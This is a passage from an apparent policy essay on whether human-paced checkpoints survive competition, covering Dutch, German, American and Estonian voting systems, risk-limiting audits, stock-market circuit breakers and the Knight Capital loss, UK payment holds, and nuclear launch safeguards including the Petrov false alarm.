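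In a hand count, people must read every ballot before there is a result, so the checkpoint is human-paced and relies on a record people can read. A paperless voting machine removes both the wait and that record. A scanner produces a first result without the wait but keeps the paper ballots, so officials can still hold back the final result until people have checked some or all of them.

The advantage of scanners is that people can catch a faulty one by reading the ballots. The scanners themselves are not inherently more trustworthy. The commission noted that by 2007 California had wholly or partly withdrawn its approval from every scanner supplier.

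### The Netherlands abandons its machines

The Dutch government commissioned a voting machine from a research organisation and the manufacturer Nedap in the late 1960s, according to *Electronic Voting Project Management in the Netherlands* by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American non-profit that supports elections abroad. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, by Jacobs and Pieters, dates large-scale use to the 1990s. By the local elections of March 2006, 97.7% of municipalities used voting machines, which counted votes quickly and needed fewer staff.

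NDI's *Netherlands* found that the Dutch interior ministry lacked the technical knowledge to regulate the voting machines and let the companies that sold them set too many of the standards. It also found that the ministry ignored warnings, including problems with similar machines in Ireland, and that the political parties trusted the system too much to examine it.

A small group of campaigners called "We do not trust voting computers" examined a Nedap machine and published a report on it in October 2006, according to EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007). They showed that someone alone with the machine for a few minutes could replace the chips that held its program, and that it gave off radio signals from which a person nearby might work out how somebody was voting.

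The second of two government commissions, the Election Process Advisory Commission, preferred paper because everyone can understand and check it, but found hand counting slow and prone to error. It recommended that voters choose on a machine that prints a ballot, check the printout and put it in a box, and that a separate machine count the printouts. It estimated that the hardware would cost about €60.9 million, excluding custom software and shielding against radio signals.

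On 27 September 2007, the day the report came out, the government announced that it would withdraw the rules it had used to approve the machines. Four days later a district court decertified every Nedap machine in the country, and the government had already withdrawn its approval of the only other make, according to NDI's 2013 account of the decision. In 2008 the government also decided against the ballot printers, and Dutch voters went back to marking paper ballots with a red pencil.

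The missing record was only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. Pieters argues in *Combatting electoral traces* that the radio signals were the crucial issue in the Netherlands, although other countries seemed untroubled by them. That makes the Dutch case weaker evidence that people value legible records. In June 2016, the lower house voted down a bill to revive electronic voting, according to cyberwar.nl's *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015, updated 2016), even though the experiment behind the bill involved printed ballots that people could check.

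The reversal also counts against a strong reading of Hughes's idea of momentum. Nearly every municipality had bought the machines, trained staff to use them and come to rely on them, yet the machines were gone within about two years of the campaigners' report.

### The German standard: checking without expertise

Germany began trying mechanical voting machines in 1961, but they never became common because they were expensive to buy, move and store and saved relatively little time. Electronic machines made by Nedap were more widely used, and roughly two million people in five states voted on them in the 2005 federal election. Two voters objected to the election and went to court after parliament dismissed their complaints.

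The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* found that this use of the machines was unconstitutional. The court reasoned that elections in a republic are the business of all citizens, so monitoring them is also a task for citizens. Anyone must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge." An on-screen confirmation of the vote isn't enough, because the voter still has to trust the machine that displays it. A printed total isn't enough either, because it shows only whether the number of votes matches the number of voters.

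The interior ministry had argued that its safeguards made manipulation as unlikely as it was with paper. It had a federal institute test a sample machine, and officials sealed and guarded the others. The court replied that no combination of such measures could make up for citizens' inability to check the count themselves. Even publishing the software would add little, because only specialists could evaluate it. The court was also concerned that one faulty program can corrupt the votes on every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying a paper election requires tampering with many ballots at a high risk of discovery.

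The court also did not accept speed as a justification. The constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close, and German officials could usually announce a preliminary one within hours without voting machines.

The judgment left the 2005 result in place and did not ban voting machines. It expressly allowed machines that print each vote for the voter to check, and scanners that read paper ballots. But NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* reports that Germany had made no further moves to adopt machines that meet the court's standard. The whole count therefore stayed manual, though the court had not required this, probably because a compliant machine would have cost extra and saved only a few hours.

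This standard is unusual because making the machines more reliable isn't enough to meet it. Airline regulators might accept a single pilot if monitoring systems became good enough, but a German voting machine with a perfect record would still fail if voters had to take that record on trust.

### The American detour

Paperless voting machines spread in the United States partly because paper ballots had failed. The 2000 presidential election came down to Florida, where officials held punch cards up to the light to decide whether a half-detached scrap of card counted as a vote. In 2002, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which gave states money to replace punch-card and lever machines. Many counties bought touchscreens that recorded votes directly into memory, so officials no longer had to interpret unclear ballots.

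By the 2016 election, about 28% of registered voters lived in places that used only direct-recording machines and 47% in places that used only scanned paper ballots, according to Pew Research Center. Some of these machines also printed a paper record. Russian hackers attacked election systems that year, which drew attention to security concerns that experts had raised for years. States then quickly replaced their paperless machines, with more than $800 million in federal help, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. It estimates that the share of votes with a paper record rose from 82% in 2016 to 93% in 2020 and about 98% in 2024. Part of the 2020 increase came from voting by mail during the pandemic.

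The return to paper isn't quite complete. In December 2025 Louisiana was the only state that didn't use paper ballots statewide, according to Votebeat (2025). A few counties in states such as Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana also still had paperless machines, mostly because they were rural and couldn't afford to replace them. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts the February 2026 split at 69% hand-marked paper ballots, 27% ballot-marking devices and 4% paperless machines. Its 96% for paper is probably not a fall from 98%, since the two organisations may be counting different things.

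A ballot-marking device lets the voter choose on a screen, then prints a ballot for a scanner. This helps people who can't mark paper by hand, but the printout is a good record only if voters read it before they hand it in. Some devices print both text and a barcode, and the scanner counts the barcode, which voters can't read. An auditor who reads the text can still catch a mismatch between the two.

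### How a few hundred ballots can test millions

Paper ballots make a full recount possible, but a risk-limiting audit is quicker. People draw ballots at random and read them until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If that evidence doesn't appear, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong winner. At a limit of 5%, if the machines named the wrong winner, there is at least a 95% chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count.

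The best-known version, BRAVO, keeps a running score that starts at 1. If the machines reported 55% for Alice and 45% for Bob, each ballot for Alice multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The audit stops when the score passes 1 divided by the risk limit, as *RAIRE* (2019) explains. With a 5% risk limit, the score must pass 20.

This works because the score is unlikely to reach 20 if the machines are wrong. If the race was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or by 0.9, which average to 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with one euro has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. If Bob really won, the chance is even lower.

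If Alice really did win by 10 points, the score tends to rise, and the expected number of ballots is approximately

2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*²

where *α* is the risk limit and *m* is the margin as a fraction. Rivest (2015), in *DiffSum*, gives this as the estimate for BRAVO. At a 5% limit, the top of the formula is about 6. With a 10-point margin, *m* is 0.1, so people should expect to read about 6/0.01, or 600, ballots. With a 1-point margin, they should expect 6/0.0001, or 60,000.

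| Margin | Expected ballots | Share of 5 million ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 | 0.003% |
| 10 points | 600 | 0.012% |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 0.05% |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 1.2% |

The formula for the audit's sample size doesn't include the number of ballots cast, so a state with five million voters and a town with 50,000 both need about 600 ballots to check a 10-point win. Halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots needed, and for a 1-point win the town may as well count everything. The audit therefore puts most of the human effort into close races, where a small error could change the winner.

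These figures are averages, and an unlucky sample takes longer. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests starting with a sample two to four times as large to have roughly a 90% chance of finishing in one round. If auditors can match each paper ballot to the scanner's record of it, they usually need to check far fewer ballots.

Georgia was still using paperless voting machines in 2018. In 2020, Joe Biden won the state by about a quarter of a percentage point. The formula gives a sample of almost a million ballots for a margin that small, so officials had every county count its presidential ballots by hand, about five million in all. The count confirmed the winner and turned up several thousand votes that counties had missed.

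Officials in 49 states now check results in some way after an election, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, but many of these checks are not risk-limiting. A common alternative is to recount a fixed share of precincts, which can be far more than necessary in a landslide and too little in a close race.

An audit also depends on officials storing the ballots securely and on the ballots showing what voters chose. Similarly, checking any legible record, including AI reasoning that people can read, is of little use if the record doesn't reflect what happened. An audit might not meet the German standard either, because although anyone can read 600 ballots, understanding why 600 are enough takes some statistics.

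### Estonia votes online

Estonia, by contrast, has let everyone vote online in national and local elections since 2005, and in the parliamentary election of March 2023 just over half of all votes were cast that way. Voters identify themselves with a state-issued digital identity and can vote as often as they like during the voting period. Only the last vote counts, and a paper vote overrides any online one, so a person who votes under pressure can change the vote later.

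Since 2013 voters have been able to check their vote with a second device. The voting program displays a code, and for a short time afterwards a phone app can scan it and show which candidate the server has recorded. Later versions also produce a mathematical proof that the server decrypted the votes correctly, and auditors check this proof with software.

These checks make tampering harder to hide, because malware on a laptop would have to get past the phone check as well, and large-scale tampering should be detected if many people use the app. But they are not human-legible in the German sense, since the voter is comparing one device with another and most citizens cannot understand the proof. A team led by University of Michigan researchers studied the system in 2013, built a copy in a laboratory and showed how attackers could change votes through voters' computers or the counting server.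 In 2014 the team urged Estonia to stop using the system. Estonian officials replied that the attacks were impractical in a real election, and nobody has shown that one ever changed a result.

In Estonia's 2023 election, the nationalist party EKRE led while officials were reporting paper votes but fell behind when they added the online ones. EKRE asked the Supreme Court to annul the online vote, and the court refused. Online voters may have preferred other parties, as earlier elections suggest. But officials could not settle the matter by counting the online votes by hand in front of EKRE's observers, as they could have with paper ballots.

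Estonia's choice may be reasonable. Voting online is convenient, and some people might not vote otherwise. The Dutch commission that rejected paperless machines in polling stations recommended internet voting for citizens abroad, because it thought access mattered more for them than transparency.

### What counting by hand costs

The Netherlands has the best recent figures on the labour and money a human count requires. Around 100,000 people help at each election, and some municipalities struggle to recruit enough. In 2023, several municipalities suspended counting on election night because the counters were exhausted. The government gave municipalities an extra €60 million for the early election of October 2025, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

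Van Doorn, Dümmer and colleagues (2025) found in *MKBA Elektronisch stemmen tellen* that counting paper ballots by machine instead of by hand in every polling station would cost €201.7 million over eight years and save €16.9 million. Most of the counters are volunteers who work for a few hours about once a year, so replacing them would save little. The savings exceeded the cost only at the central locations where some municipalities finish their counts. Machines there would cost €7.2 million and save €8.7 million, and only the larger municipalities would benefit.

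Hand counting was also fairly accurate. Van Doorn and colleagues report 83 known discrepancies per 100,000 votes in the 2023 parliamentary election, down from 137 in 2021. Some of these were not counting errors, since a voter can leave with a ballot. After reading how the current count worked, 76% of a citizens' panel had some or much trust in it, compared with only 53% for a machine count. The panel had to imagine the machine, so trust might recover with experience.

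Other places have made different choices. According to van Doorn and colleagues, Norway is happy with the scanners it uses alongside a hand count, while London returned to hand counting in 2024, mainly to save money, after more than two decades of machine counting.

In September 2025 the Dutch minister told parliament that electronic counting was not cost-efficient for now, and that any future version would have to include a manual check. The government is instead making it easier to count by hand. The current ballot lists every candidate of every party and can be very large. In March 2026, eleven municipalities tried a smaller one, and polling staff found it quicker and easier to count, according to the ministry's *Evaluatie experimenten met het nieuwe stembiljet tijdens de gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026* (2026). But 0.65% of votes were invalid, compared with 0.27% nationally. The minister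 plans to introduce a bill in 2027 so that the whole country can use the new ballot in 2029.

The smaller ballot makes hand counting cheaper, which weakens the case for counting machines, but it is also the first Dutch ballot small enough for a machine to count.

Supporters of the competition view can argue that voting is a weak test of it, since counting votes until midnight does little harm and doesn't make a country fall behind others. They can add that many Estonians switched to online voting once their government offered it as a more convenient option. Supporters of the view that people choose can point to the Netherlands, where voting machines had spread to nearly every municipality before a few campaigners, a commission and a court got rid of them. They can also cite Germany, where a court decided that the ability to check the count matters more than speed.

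## Stock markets and bank transfers: pauses added back to fast systems

Unlike election offices, stock exchanges can lose business to faster rivals, because traders who don't want to wait can send their orders elsewhere. Computers now do almost all the matching of buyers and sellers that people once did on trading floors. But since 1988, exchanges and regulators have built in pauses that stop trading when prices move too far.

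### How people stopped matching trades

For most of the twentieth century, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a specialist, a trader at a fixed spot on the floor who matched orders and kept a list of those waiting for a better price. When buyers or sellers were missing, the specialist had a duty to trade with the firm's own money. A trade could therefore wait while a person looked at the orders. Specialists could also profit from seeing those orders. In 2004, five specialist firms agreed to pay about $240 million to settle charges that they had put their own trades ahead of their customers'.

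In electronic matching, a computer ranks waiting orders by price and then by time of arrival, and executes a trade as soon as a buyer's price meets a seller's. This is much cheaper than employing people to match orders. London's trading floor emptied within months of the market's deregulation in October 1986. In the United States, electronic networks took business from dealers in the 1990s. In 2001, American exchanges finished switching from fractions of a dollar to cents. This narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which specialists earned on their trades.

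Regulation then put slow exchanges at a greater disadvantage. A long-standing rule required brokers to respect a better price displayed on another exchange. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a new version that protected only prices a computer could trade against immediately. Brokers could ignore a price if a person on the trading floor had to accept the order.

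The NYSE automated most of its trading over the next two years. According to the SEC's 2010 review of market structure, the average wait for a small order there fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from 79% to 25%. This resembles the selection against slower firms described earlier, except that a regulator helped decide how much business a slow exchange would lose. The NYSE also kept losing business after it sped up, so its slow floor can't have been the only reason customers left.

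### Market-wide halts since 1988

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Trading broke down in places because people and machines could not handle all the orders. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that planned, coordinated halts would be better than accidental ones, and the exchanges adopted the first such halts, called circuit breakers, in 1988.

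The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces how the circuit breaker rules changed. Exchanges and trading firms wrote it at the SEC's request.

| Year | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 points (then 12%): 1 hour | 400 points (then 19%): 2 hours | None |
| 1996 | 250 points: 30 minutes | 400 points: 1 hour | None |
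| 1997 | 350 points: 30 minutes | 550 points: 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | Dow down 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

The 2012 rules are still in force. They measure how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. Each of the two 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither can begin at or after 3:25 p.m.

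The exchanges justified the shorter halts of 1996 by saying that technology could handle a flood of orders faster. People hadn't become any quicker at understanding a crash, so the exchanges were treating a halt mainly as time for the system to catch up.

The thresholds were also set in points, so they became outdated as share prices rose. On 27 October 1997, the first halt under these rules began when the Dow had lost 350 points, by then only 4.5%. The Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 days since 1945. After trading resumed, it lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and the market closed early. The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds.

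A halt applies to every US stock exchange at once, so no exchange can win customers by staying open. Individual stocks have their own limits, which regulators introduced after the crash of May 2010.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. Investors can use it to bet on the whole market, or protect themselves against a fall, with one trade. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, reconstructed the events in findings published with the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

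- **2:32 p.m.** The Dow was already down about 2.5% when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.
- **2:41 p.m.** High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began to sell contracts they had recently bought. They traded heavily with each other, which raised the volume and so made the fund's program sell faster.
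- **2:45:13 p.m.** In the next 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-mini fell 1.7%.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** An automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market, paused trading in the contract for five seconds.
- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumed. The E-mini steadied and then began to recover.
- **About 2:47 p.m.** The Dow reached its low, roughly 9% below the previous day's close. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent.
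- **3:00 p.m.** Most stocks had returned to prices that made sense.

The Dow's fall never reached the 10% threshold then in force, so the stock market stayed open throughout. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

CME Group (2010) attributes the recovery to the five-second pause, which gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing fits, but one episode can't show that prices wouldn't have recovered anyway. Five seconds is long enough for a program to recalculate or for a trader already at the screen to press a button, but too short for anyone to find out why the market is falling, so the pause was not a human-paced checkpoint. It probably helped by interrupting programs that were reacting to each other.

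Many trading firms had their own human-paced checkpoints, which may have made the crash in single stocks worse. The firms had set their programs to stop after large price moves so that staff could assess the situation before trading again. Many programs stopped at about the same time while the exchanges stayed open. Orders to sell "at any price" were then matched with leftover bids of a cent, which firms had posted only because they had to quote some price. Each firm's decision to stop was sensible, but investors who were still selling needed buyers. An exchange-wide pause avoids this problem because sellers have to wait too.

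In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock that moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The exchanges later replaced this with price bands, which the SEC made permanent in April 2019, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). The earlier rule halted trading only after bad trades had happened, but the bands prevent a stock from trading more than a set percentage above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is usually 5% for large companies and 10% for others, and wider for very low-priced stocks. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

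### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of US stock trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, at about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the loss in detail.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched that function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. When customers' orders reached the missed server, it kept sending new orders to the market even after it had bought or sold enough. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

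Staff had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Above all, the system kept trading while they investigated. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers as well.

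Knight had human oversight but no checkpoint. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. This human-paced checkpoint would have taken little time or effort, since one short review would have covered millions of trades. Knight also lacked an automatic limit to stop orders once the firm had taken on too much risk, although an SEC rule adopted in 2010 required one. Such a limit would have given staff time to find the fault.

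Market-wide halts didn't help, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so the index hardly moved. The loss fell on Knight itself, which had merged with a rival by July 2013, but self-interest had not been enough to make the firm careful. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in a similar way.

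### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide halts introduced in 2012 were first used in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Trading stopped four times that month, each time for 15 minutes after a 7% fall. The falls below are measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
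| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. Prices were also less volatile from second to second after trading resumed, though still about as volatile as on other days that spring.

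This is good evidence that the halts worked mechanically, but weaker evidence that they calmed traders. A halt begins when trading is at its wildest, so trading would probably calm somewhat even without one. No similar market stayed open for comparison, and the report was a self-assessment. The index also fell further after every halt.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

The prospect of a trading halt could cause the panic that the halt is meant to stop. Investors who expect the market to close may rush to sell first, which pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a more recent modelling paper by Hui Chen and colleagues, also finds that a halt can make prices more volatile as they near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

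China's experience seemed to confirm this. On 4 January 2016, its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in the main index and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when it closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the mechanism from 8 January. Prices might have fallen sharply anyway, because China's currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But once trading resumed after the first halt, investors had a strong reason to sell at once, because they knew that another 2% fall would prevent them from selling until the next day.

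The American evidence from 2020 suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, tested the theory fairly directly by studying detailed trading data, and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The working group's own argument is less convincing. It reasoned that 7% was not a magnet because prices kept falling below it, but the theory is about what happens before the halt. The halt on 16 March began one second after the market opened, so investors had almost no time to rush to trade before it.

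These findings are compatible if the effect of a halt depends on its design. In the United States, the first two thresholds are 6 percentage points apart, and the market closes for the day only after a 20% fall. In China the gap was 2 points, and the second threshold ended trading for the day. The American rules of 1997 had a similar flaw, because a second halt late in the day meant an early close. The working group accepts that this may have added to the selling. Investors probably have less reason to sell ahead of a short pause than ahead of a closure. Nobody has seen how they behave as the US market nears its 20% threshold.

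### What people can do during a halt

During a 15-minute trading halt, a trader can check whether a price is a mistake, and a fund can look for cash to repay its lenders. Investors can cancel orders or place new ones for the reopening auction, which gathers the orders and sets a single price.

A trading halt gives people time to decide but doesn't require a decision, because it ends on a timer whether or not anyone has understood what happened. It is therefore a weaker checkpoint than a clerk who must unlock a till. A halt also can't change bad news or make anyone buy, and it can hurt investors who need to sell to raise cash.

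One step in the March 2020 trading halts depended on people. CME staff heard about each halt on a conference call and then stopped the exchange's stock-index futures by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total during the four delays.

Another pause, the nightly close, has almost disappeared. On 6 December 2026, major US exchanges began trading 23 hours a day, five days a week. EconoTimes' *Several U.S. Exchanges Target 23-Hour Trading From Dec. 6* (2026) describes a schedule that runs from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, New York time, with a one-hour break each evening in between. The largest exchanges had previously closed for about eight hours each night.

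The move to overnight trading is mostly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). It is also partly a response to cryptocurrency and prediction markets, according to The National's *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week* (2026). This fits the competition view well, because no rule made all of these markets close at night.

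Longer hours could also leave more trading not covered by market-wide halts. The system the working group described in 2021 started tracking the index only at 9:30 a.m., and the trading firm Optiver complains in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that coordinated rules don't apply in extended hours. Futures have had their own overnight price limits, and individual exchanges can set limits too, but investors could still move to any market that stayed open.

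### Making speed less valuable

Exchanges can also reduce what a trader gains by being first. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). IEX receives prices from other exchanges without this delay, so when a stock's price changes elsewhere, it can update certain waiting orders before a fast trader can take advantage of the old price.

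IEX's 350-microsecond delay protects slow traders but is too short for a person to make a decision. The SEC decided that IEX's prices still counted as immediate under the 2005 rule because the delay was so small. If the delay were long enough for a person to read an order, brokers could ignore IEX's prices.

IEX has kept its delay for years though no law requires it, which shows that a slightly slower firm can survive if some customers want what it offers. But IEX handles only a few percent of US stock trading. NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the same company as the NYSE, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.

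Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a bigger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied the E-mini in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moves, the other is briefly out of date, and the first trader to notice can make an almost certain profit. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the same. Firms were therefore spending more and more on speed to compete for the same profits.

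They suggested that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. Suppose one trader is faster than another by a time *δ*, and an auction takes place every *τ*. The extra speed matters only if news arrives so close to the end of the period that the fast trader can respond in time and the slow one can't. If news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of this is

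*δ*/*τ*

A trader with a speed advantage of 0.1 milliseconds always wins the race in a continuous market. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, that advantage matters for only one piece of news in a thousand. Even then, several fast traders would have to compete on price, because arriving first within the period wouldn't help them.

Large exchanges have mostly not adopted the idea. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In later work with Robin Lee, Budish and Shim suggested that exchanges hold back because they earn money by selling fast connections and data, and would lose income if speed mattered less. A regulator could require batch auctions everywhere, and traders would then lose less by being a few milliseconds slow. But a tenth of a second is still far too short for a person, and the auctions would not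 reduce the cost of stopping for ten minutes to think.

### Delayed bank payments in the UK

Transfers between British bank accounts used to take about three working days. Since 2008, a system called Faster Payments has usually moved the money within seconds. The speed also helps criminals who pose as a bank, a seller or a romantic partner and persuade people to send them money. In this crime, called authorised push payment fraud, the customer approves the transfer, so simply asking them to confirm it may not help.

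UK rules normally require a bank transfer to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, an amendment has let banks take up to four business days after they receive the payment order. A bank may do this only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer and needs time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must find those grounds by the end of the next business day, tell the customer about the delay unless the law forbids telling them, and cover any interest or charges that result from the delay.

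Holding a suspicious bank transfer is a human-paced checkpoint in the full sense, because the payment waits while people make enquiries. It is also selective, since software can pass most payments in seconds and pick out a few for staff to examine. A false alarm could still delay a house purchase, and a victim who trusts the criminal may insist that the payment is genuine.

Banks don't have to use the extra time, but another rule gives them a financial reason to. Since 7 October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have generally had to share the cost of repaying victims of this fraud, up to £85,000.

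There is little evidence yet of how well the delays work. According to the trade body UK Finance, losses to this kind of fraud fell from £459.7 million in 2023 to £450.7 million in 2024, but the new power existed for only the last two months of 2024. Later figures will also be hard to interpret, because the repayment rule began just over three weeks before the new power did.

The competition view explains the end of the specialists and the shrinking nightly close. It is also consistent with the survival of trading halts, because every exchange must observe them. The opposing view is supported by regulators' decisions to add pauses after the crashes of 1987 and 2010 and to give British banks days to question a payment that takes seconds. But the pauses that lasted are rare or selective, and nobody has brought back a person to approve ordinary trades.

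## Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons: human decisions under military competition

Nuclear launch is a hard test for the view that human-paced checkpoints can last, because the rivals are armed, no authority stands above them, and the weapons arrive within minutes. A nuclear-armed state that hesitates for ten minutes under attack could lose its missiles and its government, whereas a British bank that holds a suspicious payment for four days may annoy a customer. If military-economic adaptationism holds for single checkpoints anywhere, it should hold for nuclear launch.

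No nuclear-armed state is known to let a machine order a launch by itself. Conventional forces, which also face armed rivals and short deadlines, have given machines more of the decision to fire.

### The human steps in a launch

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Satellites and radars take some of that time to detect the launch, and officers take more to judge whether the warning is real. An American president might then have about ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch the country's land-based missiles before they could be destroyed.

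Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. The president doesn't need anyone's agreement, but must use codes from a card to prove to the Pentagon that the order is genuine. A command centre then sends a short coded message to the launch crews. In an underground control centre for land-based missiles, two officers compare the message with codes from a locked safe. They then turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew elsewhere normally has to do the same.

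This two-person rule stops a single officer from launching a missile, but the crews check only whether the order is genuine. Only the president and any advisers who can join the call in time consider whether to use nuclear weapons.

Many weapons also have coded locks, officially called permissive action links. Without the right code, the crew can't arm the weapon.

### Why states accepted safeguards that could slow a launch

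Military planners want nuclear weapons to work every time the president orders their use and never otherwise. A lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it could also block a genuine order if the code fails to arrive.

In 1960, members of Congress who visited NATO bases in Europe found lone American sentries guarding nuclear bombs on allied aircraft. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons there. The locks added little delay, since a command centre could send the code with the order. They also gave Kennedy, who had to approve them, more control, because an allied pilot or a rebellious officer could no longer easily start a nuclear war without the president.

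Officers under pressure to launch quickly may have weakened some of these locks. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, later said that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which would have made the lock almost useless. In 2014 the Air Force denied ever using such a code. Britain acknowledges that its submarine missiles have no coded lock. A crew can launch them without a code from shore, in case an attack destroys the government before anyone can send one, but several crew members must act together.

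Submarines also reduce the need to hurry, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a warning has a probability *p* of being real. If the attack is real, waiting costs *V*, because the enemy destroys weapons that the state could have fired. If the alarm is false, launching costs *W*, because the state has started a nuclear war. Waiting is better when

*pV* < (1 − *p*)*W*, which means *p* < *W*/(*V* + *W*)

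If *W* is nine times *V*, leaders should wait unless they are more than 90% sure of the attack. If most of their weapons are on submarines the enemy can't find, *V* is much smaller. If that makes *W* 99 times *V*, they should wait unless they are more than 99% sure. A state with only a few missiles, in known locations near an enemy, has a larger *V* and so a stronger reason to hurry.

### Petrov and other false alarms

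On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, confirmed the incident in the 1990s.

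We know Petrov's reasons mainly from interviews he gave years later. He said that an American first strike would surely have used more than five missiles, that he didn't trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had detected nothing.

Petrov, whom popular accounts often credit with preventing a nuclear war, had no power to launch anything. His job was to pass warnings up to people who would have had other information. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even have considered launching on the evidence of a single system, though Russia had an obvious interest in saying so. If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had only minutes to find the error, at a time of high tension. How they would have reacted is unknown.

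Petrov's doubts were reasonable even without hindsight. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites always detect a real attack but also raise a false alarm one night in a thousand. Then an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If the radars also report missiles, and they wrongly confirm one false alarm in a hundred, the chance rises to about 50%. It therefore helps to wait for the radars and to have an officer who knows how often new equipment fails.

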